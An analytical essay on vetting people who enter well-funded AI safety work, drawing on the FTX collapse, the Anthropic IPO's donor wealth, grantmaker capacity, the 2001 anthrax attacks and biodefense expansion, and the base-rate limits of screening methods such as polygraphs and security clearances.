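Sam Bankman-Fried ran FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and was one of the best-known supporters of effective altruism. In February 2022 his foundation launched the FTX Future Fund, which promised to give away at least $100 million that year to improve humanity's long-term prospects. By September it had committed about $160 million, part of it to AI safety. FTX collapsed in November. The fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund probably couldn't pay many of the grants it had promised. Bankman-Fried had taken billions of dollars from his customers, and he is now serving a 25-year prison sentence.

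Bankman-Fried put far more money into an AI company than into AI safety grants. As Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* notes, he was an early investor in Anthropic through FTX and his trading firm, Alameda Research. He invested about $500 million, most of what Anthropic had raised by mid-2022. The people handling FTX's bankruptcy later sold the shares for about $1.3 billion, which went towards repaying its customers and other creditors. Anthropic kept the $500 million because it had sold shares in return.

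The charities were in a worse position because they had received gifts. US law lets a bankrupt company's administrators reclaim some payments made before the collapse, even from people who knew nothing about the fraud. Effective Ventures, the charity that 80,000 Hours then belonged to, agreed to pay back nearly $27 million. The Alignment Research Center, where METR began, chose to return a $1.25 million grant because it believed the money belonged to FTX's customers and creditors. Other recipients lost money they were counting on. Some people had left their jobs to start AI safety projects when funding seemed plentiful, and then had to compete for much less money.

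Bankman-Fried's reputation as a generous donor probably made people trust him more, so the organizations that praised him may have unwittingly helped him.

After FTX collapsed, people in effective altruism proposed better background checks on large donors, more independent boards and safer ways to report misconduct. A background check might not have caught Sam Bankman-Fried. Professional investors put hundreds of millions of dollars into FTX without discovering the fraud, and a small charity would have had less chance of seeing the accounts. A system for collecting complaints looks more promising, because years before the collapse, people who had left Alameda had warned leading effective altruists about how Bankman-Fried did business. Their warnings came before the theft at FTX, but they were a good reason not to make him the public face of the movement.

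Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity for wild animals, told the Associated Press that effective altruists have also learned not to rely too heavily on one funder (*Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, carried by KSL). Having several funders helps even when nobody spots the bad donor. Suppose each donor has a 5% chance of failing in a given year. A charity with one donor has a 5% chance of losing all its income. With four equal donors who fail independently, the chance of losing everything is less than 1 in 100,000, though the chance of losing at least a quarter is about 19%. But if all four are rich because they own shares in the same AI company, they may all fail at once.

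### Leaving safety work to build AI

In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, announced that he was leaving to lead a start-up called Mechanize. Two other Epoch researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, joined him. Epoch studies how fast AI is improving and what drives it. Mechanize wants AI to replace human workers throughout the economy, and people on social media attacked Besiroglu for it, according to *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025). The head of PauseAI US, which campaigns to stop the development of more powerful AI, called him a traitor.

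The founders of Mechanize took part in debates about AI safety for years and concluded that the case for catastrophic risk was weaker than many of their colleagues believed, and that faster economic growth would do enormous good. Nobody has accused them of taking secrets. A person can honestly disagree from the start or change her mind later, and no background check would detect either.

Working at Epoch probably helped Mechanize's founders. Someone who studies which inputs drive AI progress learns where a start-up could speed it up, and gains a reputation that makes it easier to raise money and hire. Open Philanthropy had funded Epoch, so it indirectly helped prepare them to start a company it might never have chosen to support. But other companies also sell data and practice tasks for training AI to do office work, and they would probably do much of the same business if Mechanize didn't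 exist.

*MATS alumni impact analysis* reports that one of the 72 alumni who responded to a 2024 survey (1.4%) was working on AI capabilities, meaning work to make models more powerful, while 78% were doing alignment research, either in a job or independently. The survey covered people who had completed one of the program's first four rounds. Two other former fellows working on capabilities responded too late to be counted. Including them would give 3 out of 74 (4.1%), but MATS considers that figure misleading because it leaves out other late respondents.

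The categories are blurry. One of the three described their work as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic". Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, when it learns from huge amounts of text. Another was also on Anthropic's pretraining team, and the third worked with an incubator on start-ups intended to make AI safer. By contrast, people on safety teams at the big AI companies generally counted as alignment researchers, though some of their work also improves products.

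The larger problem is that more than half of the former fellows, about 85 people, didn't respond, and those who had left safety work may have been less willing to answer. If one in five of the non-respondents had gone into capabilities, the share among all former fellows would be about 11%. A newer MATS survey, with 123 responses, doesn't settle the question because it doesn't separate safety jobs at the leading AI companies from other jobs there. MATS also warns that successful former fellows were more likely to take part.

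Even 11% would mean most former fellows stayed in safety or went into something unrelated to building AI. But this percentage is a poor measure of the harm. Ten former fellows who become ordinary engineers at a company with thousands may hardly affect its progress, while one who discovers a much cheaper way to train models could speed up the whole industry.

### Employees who become major donors

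Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Investors had valued it at $380 billion in February, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions*. The seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, which were worth $112 billion at the November price. Dagens PS notes that these promises are voluntary and that the founders can withdraw them.

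Other money could come from the company and its staff. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which relays estimates from TechCrunch, divides the total like this:

| Source | Possible amount |
|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which holds 5% of the company's shares | $80 billion |
| Donations that employees have pledged | $23 billion |
| Anthropic's contributions to match those pledges | $53 billion |

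The founders' promises may overlap with the employee pledges, so adding $112 billion to this total could count some money twice. The figures also depend on the share price, which fell below the initial price within days. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Much of the money will go to other causes, such as global health and animal welfare. The fund's first commitment was $200 million to study how AI affects workers.

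Even so, ordinary employees could become major donors. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, and about half take part in its donation program, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). If those participants made all the pledges, the average would be nearly $9 million each, or about $29 million with the company's contribution. The typical amount must be much lower, because early employees own far more shares than recent ones. But someone who joined Anthropic as a researcher may soon be able to fund a new AI safety organization without any experience of judging whether it is a good idea.

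Wealth on this scale may also change who applies to Anthropic and who stays. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has reportedly worried about keeping employees who care about the mission. Fortune (2026) reports that the company now asks job candidates how they would feel if it abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate wrote online that they had honestly answered "no, I would not be happy". Someone who cared only about money would have good reason to say the opposite, so the question may filter out candid people as well as greedy ones.

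Donors who own Anthropic shares also have a conflict of interest. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Anthropic employees could favor similar projects because they share information, friends, advisers and a financial interest in the company. The essay acknowledges that employees disagree with each other and that some might fund critics of the industry, as employees of drug companies sometimes do, but it claims that Anthropic employees will agree enough to influence what gets funded.

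Unselfish people can have the bias too. An employee who intends to give all her Anthropic shares to charity could sincerely worry that a law slowing the company down might halve their value, and about the good the lost money would have done. Anthropic's fund is in a similar position, because it can receive another 2% of the company's shares each time Anthropic's value rises by more than 50%. Unlike a campaign to stop training AI models, research that makes them safer and easier to sell fits comfortably with these interests.

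### Can funders check projects fast enough?

Large sums were already reaching AI safety before Anthropic employees could give away most of their shares. The estimates in *AI safety funder bulletin* imply that giving would more than triple in 2026, to about $1.8 billion. Coefficient Giving expected to give $1 billion and Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, $350 million. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, was expected to give about $250 million and had only two staff working on it. The funders listed in the bulletin had about 110 staff in total working on AI safety, not all of whom investigate grants.

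Coefficient Giving says it doesn't have enough people. A new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year and might direct more than $100 million (lukeprog, 2026, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*). Coefficient's public records show 226 AI safety grants in 2025, averaging about $1.8 million. At that average, a grantmaker directing $30 million a year would make about 17 grants and have about three weeks for each, while $100 million would mean about 56 grants and less than a week for each. Making larger grants would leave more time for each one, but each mistake would cost more.

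A commenter on lukeprog's post questions whether there is a shortage of grantmakers. The commenter estimates that the field has about 50 full-time grantmakers and 1,400 workers, and thinks one grantmaker for every 28 workers should be plenty. A Coefficient employee replies that the number of grantmakers should be compared with the number of people who could work in the field if they had funding. Coefficient's grantmakers also spend much of their time finding founders and helping them start organizations, which takes longer than judging applications.

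The blogger Scott Alexander points out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives away Tallinn's money, hires people for a month or two to investigate applicants and distribute millions of dollars. He argues that either this works and Coefficient could do the same, or it doesn't and the fund may be doing harm and should stop. lukeprog replies that many of the fund's grants go to organizations Coefficient also supports, but that he has information that makes him doubt some grants. He wonders whether people with more time and context would have made the same decisions.

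Julian Hazell, who used to work at Coefficient, writes in the same discussion that funders in the field seem to require less rigorous investigations than a year earlier, though he stresses that this is only his impression. A quick check may be enough when a well-known organization wants to renew a grant. It is riskier for a new group that plans to test dangerous models or start a company, since a mistake there could do much more harm than wasting the grant.

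Funders could reduce this risk by paying in stages and making the second payment depend on what the group did with the first. They could also hire outside experts part-time, as funders in other fields do. Staged payments work best when a project is failing and still needs the money. They give a funder much less control over a successful company, because it can find other investors, as OpenAI did.

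## What happened when biodefense expanded after the 2001 anthrax attacks?

Biodefense, the effort to protect people from biological weapons, grew enormously after somebody mailed anthrax to American journalists and politicians in 2001. As in AI safety, money arrived faster than anyone could check what people did with it. The government paid for new laboratories, and thousands more people got access to dangerous germs. In 2008, the FBI alleged that the attacker was an American biodefense scientist.

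### The letters and the suspect

In September and October 2001, letters containing anthrax spores went to two US senators, the news anchor Tom Brokaw, the *New York Post* and probably a publisher in Florida. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) counts at least 22 people who developed anthrax, five of whom died. Another 10,000 people took antibiotics as a precaution, and one contaminated mail center stayed closed for more than three years.

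The letters bore the date of the September 11 attacks and the words "Allah is great", but investigators soon looked at American scientists too. In August 2002 their interest in Steven Hatfill, who had worked at USAMRIID, the Army's biodefense laboratory in Maryland, became widely known. He had had access to Ames, the strain of anthrax in the letters, and had been taking an antibiotic that treats anthrax. But he had an infection that explained the antibiotic, and the FBI eventually cleared him.

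By 2007 new genetic tests had led the FBI to a flask of spores at the same laboratory. Bruce Ivins, who had spent more than 20 years working on anthrax vaccines, had made the spores and looked after them. He had worked alone in the laboratory late at night just before each mailing and couldn't give a good reason. Hatfill had never had access to the rooms where Ivins kept the flask. Prosecutors were preparing to charge Ivins when he died of an overdose in July 2008.

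The Department of Justice thinks Ivins wanted to save his vaccine program, which was in trouble before the attacks and recovered after them. Discover's *Army Researcher's Alleged Anthrax Attack Raises Concerns Over Biodefense Labs* quotes a former senior official at Ivins's laboratory who suspected a similar motive. He said Ivins probably didn't mean to kill anyone and "just wanted to prove 'Look, this is possible.'" If that is right, Ivins believed in his field's mission, his attempt to promote it killed five people, and he would have passed a check for loyalty or commitment.

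### How strong is the case against Ivins?

The evidence is largely circumstantial, and no court ever tested it. Investigators found no fingerprints on the envelopes, and the fibers on them matched nothing found in their searches.

The FBI asked the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences, to review its scientific methods. In 2011 the Council concluded that the genetic results were consistent with the spores having come from Ivins's flask but did not prove it, because some of the telltale mutations might have arisen independently in another culture. The Council took no position on Ivins's guilt. Alice Gast, who chaired the review, called the evidence "not as definitive as stated", according to Arab News. The FBI replied that it had relied on the whole investigation, not just the science.

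The Council also found no scientific basis for saying how much skill the attacker needed. Preparing the spores could have taken anywhere from two or three days to several months. This weakens the case because the Department of Justice had ruled out other people with access partly on the grounds that they lacked the ability or the opportunity. It also had other grounds, such as alibis.

A panel of nine experts, mostly psychiatrists, then studied Ivins's medical records with a court's permission. They found "considerable additional circumstantial evidence" of his guilt in his psychiatric history, according to KUNC's *Army Could Have Prevented Anthrax Attacks* (2011). This adds little to the case against him, because the FBI had already accused Ivins and the panel's chairman had advised the FBI on the investigation. A commentary in The Hospitalist warns that such double roles can bias experts.

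Ivins probably sent the letters. If he didn't, the attacker was still likely to be a laboratory insider or someone who got the spores from one. Laboratories around the world had samples of the Ames strain, but it came from a single cow in Texas in 1981, and nobody has recorded another natural outbreak of it.

### How much biodefense grew

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2007 that the number of laboratories built for the most dangerous germs had risen from five before the attacks to 15, including at least one still in planning. Another 1,362 laboratories at the next level down, which covers work with anthrax, were registered with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2008, according to The Scientist's *Centralize biolab oversight*.

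Biodefense funding rose quickly. The budget of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), which funds much of the research, rose from $270 million in 2002 to $1.75 billion in 2003, according to Scientific American's *Postal Anthrax Aftermath*. The article puts total spending by 2008 at $41 billion. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation put it at nearly $50 billion, but included more agencies and money they had not yet spent. Such totals cover a lot of ordinary public health work. Sell and Watson (2013) found that 88% of the civilian biodefense money in the proposed 2014 budget was for programs that also had other purposes.

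Nobody had worked out how many laboratories the country needed. By April 2004 the National Institutes of Health planned to build 20 times as much top-level laboratory space as it already had. NIAID's deputy director said that, until someone assessed the need, he couldn't tell whether the country needed six times as much space or 100 times as much. Five years later, GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) still found no such assessment. It explains that several agencies had each paid for what they thought they needed, and that none was responsible for assessing the combined risks.

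AI safety funding has a similar gap. Each funder can judge whether a new testing group is worth funding, but none is responsible for deciding how many there should be.

### Was every new researcher a potential attacker?

Richard Ebright, a microbiologist at Rutgers University, argued that the expansion had made Americans less safe. He estimated that the number of people and institutions with access to live bioweapons agents had grown 20- to 30-fold, to about 15,000 people at 400 institutions. He told Scientific American that each person was "a potential source of an attack like the 2001 attack". He also thought that such rapid hiring drastically lowered average experience and training, which would make accidents more likely.

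Ebright's argument follows the per-person risk formula, in which 20 times as many equally dangerous people pose roughly 20 times the risk. It was especially persuasive in 2008 because the country had spent billions on biodefense after an attack that seemed to have come from someone who worked in biodefense.

But his "every one" is an overstatement. The New York Times put the number of people at 14,000 and noted that not all of them could work with the most toxic substances, such as anthrax. The rules also cover germs that infect only crops or livestock, and someone who studies a potato disease can't use it to kill people. Before the expansion, about 100 scientists had access to the strain in Ivins's care. For an attack like the one in 2001, the growth of that smaller group matters more than the growth in the total.

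The attacks led NIAID to conclude that the country needed more secure laboratories to develop vaccines and drugs against biological weapons, according to GAO's *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories*. Without them, a larger attack by an insider or a foreign government might have killed many people whom a vaccine could have saved. Researchers can also use the laboratories to study natural outbreaks.

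The expansion produced results slowly. In 2002 NIAID's director, Anthony Fauci, promised a vaccine and drugs for each of some two dozen diseases within ten years. Six years later, no company was producing any of them commercially. Michael Kurilla, who ran NIAID's outside research, still thought the country was "much better off" and pointed to a safer smallpox vaccine that was nearly ready. His view had some merit, because that vaccine, now called Jynneos, became the main one used in the American response to the 2022 mpox outbreak. Ebright's argument covers only the added danger, so it isn't enough to establish that the expansion was a mistake.

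### What Ivins's record contained

The panel that studied Ivins's records concluded that the attacks "could have been anticipated — and prevented". He had sought psychiatric treatment as early as 1978, two years before the Army laboratory hired him. CBS News' *Panel* carries an Associated Press account of how the people screening him missed this:

- Ivins left his psychiatric history off the medical forms that he filled in each year.
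- On other forms he did name a psychiatrist he had seen about a year before he was hired. Background investigators never interviewed her or read her records, although he had signed several waivers that would have let them.
- In his final months at the laboratory, many colleagues saw that he was getting worse, and that he had a black eye from a drunken fall, but did not report it.

The psychiatrist who treated Ivins in the 1970s had not seen him for two decades when the attacks happened, but she immediately wondered whether he was responsible, The Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree* reports. Investigators suspected him by 2004, yet the military gave him a security clearance that September. The Army did not take away his access to the Ames strain until November 2007, after the FBI had searched his house. He could still enter other laboratories until March 2008, when he failed to report an accident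 promptly.

C. J. Peters, a virologist who had worked with Ivins, doubted that psychological screening would have caught him. Most colleagues thought Ivins was merely nerdy, and he juggled at children's parties. Peters and the panel could both be right. Ivins might well have passed an interview with a stranger, but his medical records contained information that the panel called "readily available", according to Good Morning America's *2001 Anthrax Attacks Preventable*.

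The panel's claim about prevention doesn't depend on anyone foreseeing a murder. According to the panel, the scientist's history would have disqualified him from a clearance under the normal standard, and without one he could not have worked with anthrax. But the panel studied only one man, so its findings don't show how many harmless scientists the same standard would have excluded. No panel member believes that bioterrorists fit a profile, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012).

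### The checks that followed

Since 2003, anyone who wants to work with germs or toxins on a government list has needed approval from the Federal Select Agent Program, which the CDC and the Department of Agriculture run. The FBI checks each applicant against electronic records, and an approval lasts three years. Ivins kept his access for more than four years after the program began, so he presumably passed the check.

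The check looks for a short list of legal disqualifications. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program granted 4,210 approvals and refused 18 people, or about 1 in 235. Seven of the 18 were in the country illegally, six had serious criminal convictions, three used illegal drugs, one was under indictment and one had a formal finding of mental incapacity. Four appealed and lost. Refusing these people may be sensible, but none of the grounds has much to do with whether a scientist plans an attack. Seeing a psychiatrist voluntarily, as Ivins had, does not disqualify an applicant.

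Laboratories that handle the most dangerous agents must now assess whether a person is suitable before giving access, keep assessing them afterwards, and give colleagues a way to report concerns. These rules followed a 2010 presidential order, reproduced by CustomsMobile, that required agencies to match security to the risk and limit the burden on legitimate research. Some laboratories had introduced such reliability programs earlier, but when GAO looked in 2009, nobody had evaluated whether they worked or what they cost.

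Reporting by colleagues might have stopped Ivins, at least near the end. In 2010 the Department of Agriculture set up a hotline for anonymous reports, according to a GAO follow-up. The inspectors general who run the government's confidential reporting systems have received no more than five reports a year since 2015, and only one in 2024. So few reports from nearly 9,000 approved people could mean that serious problems are rare, that laboratories deal with them internally, or that scientists still don't like to report each other.

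The workforce has also shrunk. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people at 230 institutions had approval, down from roughly 14,000 to 15,000 people at 400 institutions in 2008. A total of 105 institutions withdrew between 2015 and 2024. An institution that withdraws has to prove that it has destroyed its stocks or sent them to another registered laboratory.

### Has it happened again?

No approved worker is publicly known to have used one of these agents to attack people since 2001. This is some evidence against the strongest version of Ebright's argument. His figures imply that about 625 people had access before the expansion. If that was true for 20 years, the earlier period had about 12,500 person-years of work and one attack. If an average of 11,000 people had access from 2003 to 2024, the later period had about 242,000 person-years and no known attacks. If the annual risk per person had been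 the same throughout, a single attack would have had only about a 5% chance of falling in the earlier period.

So the later workers were probably less dangerous on average. The new checks may have helped, or the newcomers may have been less likely to work with anything suitable for an attack. But the calculation depends on Ebright's figure of 625 people with access in the years before anyone kept a register. If the number was 3,000, the 5% rises to about 20%, and the result could easily be luck.

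The clean record is also consistent with a worrying level of risk. If each approved person had a 1 in 80,000 chance of carrying out an attack each year, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no attacks in 242,000 person-years. At that level of risk, someone in today's workforce would carry out an attack about every nine years.

Attacks are easier to notice than thefts. In 2024 laboratories reported nine losses of listed agents and no thefts. Most of the losses turned out to be record-keeping problems, such as a sample that someone had used up without updating the inventory. But GAO found that laboratories have trouble tracking biological agents with current technology. A thief could take a tiny amount of bacteria and grow more without changing the number of vials in the freezer.

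### How often do laboratory workers have accidents?

Accidents are much more common than attacks. Laboratories reported 273 releases in 2024, a category that includes spills, needlesticks and animal bites, and none made anyone ill. At registered institutions, 69 people needed medical monitoring or treatment afterwards, about 1 for every 130 people with approval. Another 876 people needed it at unregistered laboratories, such as hospital laboratories that test patients' samples and learn only later what is in them. More than 90% of the people who needed this care were therefore outside the group that the FBI checks.

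The best-known estimates of infections per worker come from the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity researcher Thomas Inglesby, who in 2014 called for a moratorium on experiments intended to create new viruses that could cause a pandemic. In the records they used, NIAID's own high-security laboratories had three accidental infections in about 634,500 hours of work between 1982 and 2003, or roughly one for every 100 years of full-time work. Laboratories registered with the Federal Select Agent Program had four infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years, or 0.2% per laboratory each year.

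Lipsitch and Inglesby multiplied these rates by the chance that one infected worker would start a global outbreak, which they estimated at 5% to 60% for a newly transmissible flu virus. With the NIAID rate, a full-time worker would have a 0.05% to 0.6% chance of starting a pandemic each year. A hundred such workers would have a combined chance of 5% to 45% each year.

Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist who does this kind of flu research, replied in 2015 that general records were a poor guide to his own laboratory. His staff were vaccinated, worked under stricter containment and would go into isolation after an accident. He multiplied the reductions in risk from these precautions and concluded that people could expect to wait billions of years for a pandemic from his laboratory. Lipsitch and Inglesby answered that he had little evidence for some of the reductions and had not allowed enough for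 human error.

Fouchier's result is hard to believe, because precautions can fail together. If a tired worker doesn't notice a torn glove, she won't report it, so nobody will isolate her. But the figure of one infection per 100 worker-years also looks too high for registered laboratories today. Even if only a tenth of the 8,902 approved people worked full time with these agents, that rate would imply about nine infections a year, and there were none in 2024. The rate of 0.2% per laboratory fits better, since it would imply about one infection every three years across the 181 institutions with laboratories at the second-highest safety level.

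All these figures depend on laboratories reporting their own accidents. In 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, at work, and the university didn't tell the CDC until the following year, after a watchdog group had asked for its records. Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says* describes two accidents at the CDC itself that came to light in 2014. In one, staff may have come into contact with live anthrax, and in the other, the agency shipped a dangerous bird flu virus.

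### Where the comparison with AI safety breaks down

The government has a register of who may handle dangerous germs and where they work, so it knows exactly how many such people there are. AI safety has no such register, so anyone estimating how often insiders do harm has to guess how many people had the same access as those who did harm, as biologists had to before 2003.

Everyone on the biodefense register is allowed to handle something dangerous, while most AI safety courses and fellowships give no comparable access. Doubling the number of AI safety recruits should therefore add far fewer insiders than doubling the number of approved biologists. But access within biodefense is narrower than it reportedly is at OpenAI, where staff from unrelated projects can open the main code repository. Biodefense approval covers only particular agents and rooms, which is how the FBI could clear Hatfill.

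Germs are also physical, so an attacker has to grow them, keep them alive and deliver them without getting infected, and the attack leaves samples that investigators can study for years. Someone who steals model weights can copy them perfectly and send them anywhere, and no inspector can later confirm that every copy is gone. A guard wouldn't notice a scientist carrying a few spores on a swab, but stealing weights may be harder to hide because the files are enormous and a company can watch for large transfers leaving its network.

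## How well can vetting identify people who would cause harm?

Suppose 10,000 people apply to AI safety programs and 10 of them would go on to do serious harm. Suppose also that a check catches 80% of dangerous people and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. It would flag 8 dangerous applicants and about 500 harmless ones, so only 8 of the roughly 508 people flagged would be dangerous. The other 2 dangerous applicants would pass.

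There are so many false positives because the base rate, the share of applicants who are dangerous, is only 1 in 1,000. If the base rate is b, and the check catches a share s of dangerous people and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, the chance that a flagged person is dangerous is

s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b)).

In this example the chance is about 1.6%. If 1 in 10 applicants were dangerous, it would be 64% with exactly the same check.

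The check still provides some information, since a flagged applicant has about a 1 in 63 chance of being dangerous, compared with about 1 in 4,700 for someone who passes. A program that rejected everyone it flagged would admit 80% fewer dangerous people, but it would turn away about 62 harmless people for each dangerous one.

The real base rate in AI safety could easily be lower. Suppose 1 in 10,000 fellows were dangerous and the field trained 2,300 fellows every year, the number it expects to train in 2026. This check would then catch one dangerous fellow about every five and a half years. It would also wrongly flag 115 people every year, or roughly 625 for each dangerous fellow it caught. With so few caught, nobody could tell from experience whether the check worked.

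### Adding a second check

A program could give a second check to the people who fail the first. If it has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first check's, it will flag about 6 of the 8 dangerous people again, but only about 25 of the 500 harmless ones. About 1 in 5 of the people who fail both checks would be dangerous, so failing both is a much better reason to reject someone than failing one. But more dangerous people would get through, because they would only have to pass one of the two.

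The table shows what happens under different rules.

| Whom the program rejects | Dangerous people caught, out of 10 | Harmless people rejected, out of 9,990 | Share of rejected people who are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who fails a single check | 8 | 500 | 1.6% |
| Anyone who fails both of two checks | 6.4 | 25 | 20% |
| Anyone who fails either of two checks | 9.6 | 974 | 1% |
| Anyone who fails all of three checks | 5.1 | 1.2 | 80% |

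These figures assume that each check's errors are independent of the others', which is hard to achieve. Two interviews test how well someone makes a good impression, so a person who fools one interviewer will probably fool the other, and a nervous but harmless person may fail both. If the second interviewer always agreed with the first, the second interview would add nothing. A search of court records and a call to a former supervisor draw on different information, so they are less likely to both be wrong about the same person.

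### The polygraph

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) contains a very similar calculation. The Council reviewed the evidence on polygraph tests, which record heart rate and other physical responses while a person answers questions. The US Department of Energy was using the tests to screen staff at its laboratories.

The Council imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, taking a test with an accuracy index of 0.90. This index is the chance that a randomly chosen liar looks more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If examiners set the test to catch 8 of the 10 spies, 1,606 people fail, including about 200 loyal employees for each spy caught. If they set it to limit false alarms, 41 people fail, but 8 of the 10 spies pass.

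The check in the opening example catches 80% of dangerous people and wrongly flags only 5% of the others. A test that accurate would need an index of about 0.96, assuming that scores follow a bell curve in each group. The question about AI risks that MATS asks its applicants has an index of only about 0.65 for predicting which applicants mentors will rank. A trustworthiness questionnaire with the same index would have to flag about 6,200 of the 10,000 applicants to catch 8 of the 10 dangerous ones.

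The Council expected real polygraph screening to score below even 0.90. All 57 studies it used to measure accuracy dealt with specific incidents, usually mock crimes. Asking whether someone took a file home yesterday is easier than asking whether he has ever revealed a secret, because an honest person may be unsure how to answer the broader question. Only one field study directly tested the screening of job applicants, and it was flawed. Some people can also learn to control the responses that the machine measures. Polygraph examiners argue that laboratory studies underestimate the test's accuracy because real liars have more to fear, but the Council found no good evidence for this.

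The National Research Council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for the US Department of Energy to rely on when screening employees. It saw some use for the test as a deterrent, since people who believe it works may confess or decide not to apply. But the same belief can make managers relax other precautions. The Council advised that failing a polygraph should lead only to further investigation, not to dismissal.

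Doctors often follow a crude test with a more accurate one, but the Council knew of no such follow-up to the polygraph. It thought combining several kinds of check should help in theory, but found no serious research on whether it does in practice. The improvement from 1.6% to 20% in the table above is therefore hypothetical until someone shows that two real checks make independent mistakes.

### Records, references, interviews and work trials

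*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) describes the usual checks on a job applicant. An employer verifies the person's identity, education and work history, and looks for a criminal record. It may also look for large debts, psychological vulnerabilities or links to criminals and hostile states. Martin, a former head of the British government's center for protective security, and Mercer, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, warn that many practices in this field have little evidence behind them. The widespread use of a check is therefore weak evidence that it works.

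Identity checks are useful because they test a claim that is either true or false. Carrier Management (2026) lists job candidates who misrepresent their identity as insider threats, along with subcontractors who share their login details. Remote programs like SPAR are probably more exposed to impostors than programs where people meet in person. But an identity check can't predict what applicants will do under their real names.

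A criminal-record check finds only people whom the authorities have already caught. Many applicants to AI safety fellowships are young and have had little time to acquire a record of any kind.

A former colleague who gives a reference has seen how the applicant behaves over months, including on bad days, but applicants usually choose their own references. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), Althaus and Baumann discuss a more thorough version, in which many peers and former associates rate a person's character. They think such ratings are harder to manipulate than a person's own answers, but note that a manipulative person may have charmed, fooled or bribed the raters.

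An employer can reduce this problem by calling people whom the applicant didn't name. For example, the former Alameda staff who had warned about Sam Bankman-Fried would have told an employer more than any referee he picked. These calls take time, though, and can embarrass an applicant who hasn't told her current employer that she is looking for another job.

An interviewer can ask about gaps in a work history or find out whether an applicant understands the research she claims to have done, but judging her character is much harder. *What is malevolence?*, an essay on measuring harmful personality traits, notes that narcissists can seem especially charming at first, and that some people with such traits say they have fooled their therapists. A half-hour interview is unlikely to expose someone who can fool a therapist.

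**Work trials.** A trial of several weeks or months, such as a fellowship, shows whether someone can do the work, keeps promises and admits mistakes. It is the most realistic test of ability on this list and probably reveals carelessness too. But someone who wants access in order to misuse it has a reason to behave well until they get it. Linwei Ding worked at Google for three years before he began stealing from it, and few work trials last nearly that long.

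### Security clearances

Security clearance investigations combine most of these methods. According to Althaus and Baumann, an investigation for a top-secret clearance can include interviews with former spouses, colleagues, friends and neighbors, a review of medical and psychiatric records, and sometimes a polygraph test. Yet these investigations have not reliably kept out people who would betray their employer, which suggests that even thorough vetting cannot do so.

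Security clearance checks have missed some spies. By 1985 nearly a dozen new American espionage cases were coming to light each year, according to the essay *Espionage*, and many of those arrested had high-level clearances. The best known was John Walker, who betrayed the US Navy for 20 years (Herbig 2017, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*).

We can't tell from these failures how many spies the process stopped or discouraged from applying. Millions of Americans have held clearances, so a dozen cases a year is a very low rate, although some spies were never caught. Without the investigations, the rate might have been much higher or nearly the same. Finding out would require comparing similar groups of people with and without vetting, and governments are unlikely to give unvetted people access to secrets for such a study.

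The signs investigators look for can also go out of date. In an earlier study by Herbig, money was the only or main motive for 77 American spies before 1990, and ideology for 22. Of the 37 known to have spied since 1990, only 10 acted mainly for money, while 17 acted out of ideology or loyalty to a foreign power or cause, The Washington Times (2008) reported. Debts would have been a poor clue to that group. A rule based on birthplace would also have worked poorly, since Secrecy News reports that 65% of the spies were native-born Americans. Ideology may be the more important motive in AI safety, where people often join because they believe strongly in a cause.

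### Screening for malevolent traits

Althaus and Baumann would like to screen candidates for very powerful positions, such as heads of government and chief executives, for malevolent personalities. They focus on four traits, which psychologists call the dark tetrad:

- Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate and deceive others for one's own ends
- narcissism, an inflated sense of one's own importance and a need for admiration
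- psychopathy, which combines callousness and a lack of guilt with impulsive and antisocial behavior
- sadism, pleasure in the suffering of others

People who score high on one of these traits tend to score high on the others, so some psychologists think the traits share a "dark factor". One of the researchers behind this idea suggested that a person's score could help predict whether they will reoffend or do something worse, according to Medical Xpress' *Psychologists define the 'dark core of personality'* (2018).

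Existing tests are mostly interviews and questionnaires, and a clever person can lie in both. Althaus and Baumann also think the tests partly measure the wrong traits. A widely used psychopathy checklist adds points for impulsiveness, but a callous person with good self-control is more dangerous because he can plan and avoid getting caught. Such people are rarely diagnosed, since nothing forces them to see a therapist and they seldom go to prison, where researchers find many of their subjects.

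Althaus and Baumann propose developing "manipulation-proof" measures that a person can't easily cheat. Ratings by peers and inquiries by private investigators are possible now. Another option is a performance test that doesn't reveal which trait it measures, but from a brief look at the research, they think the few existing tests of this type have low validity. Brain scans might one day detect pleasure at someone else's pain, though this would take a lot of scientific progress. Researchers would also need known psychopaths to calibrate the scans, and the easiest to find are those who failed to hide their psychopathy.

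In 2020 this was a research proposal. 80,000 Hours only sometimes recommends work on risks from malevolent actors, because it knows of fewer good opportunities there than in its top areas.

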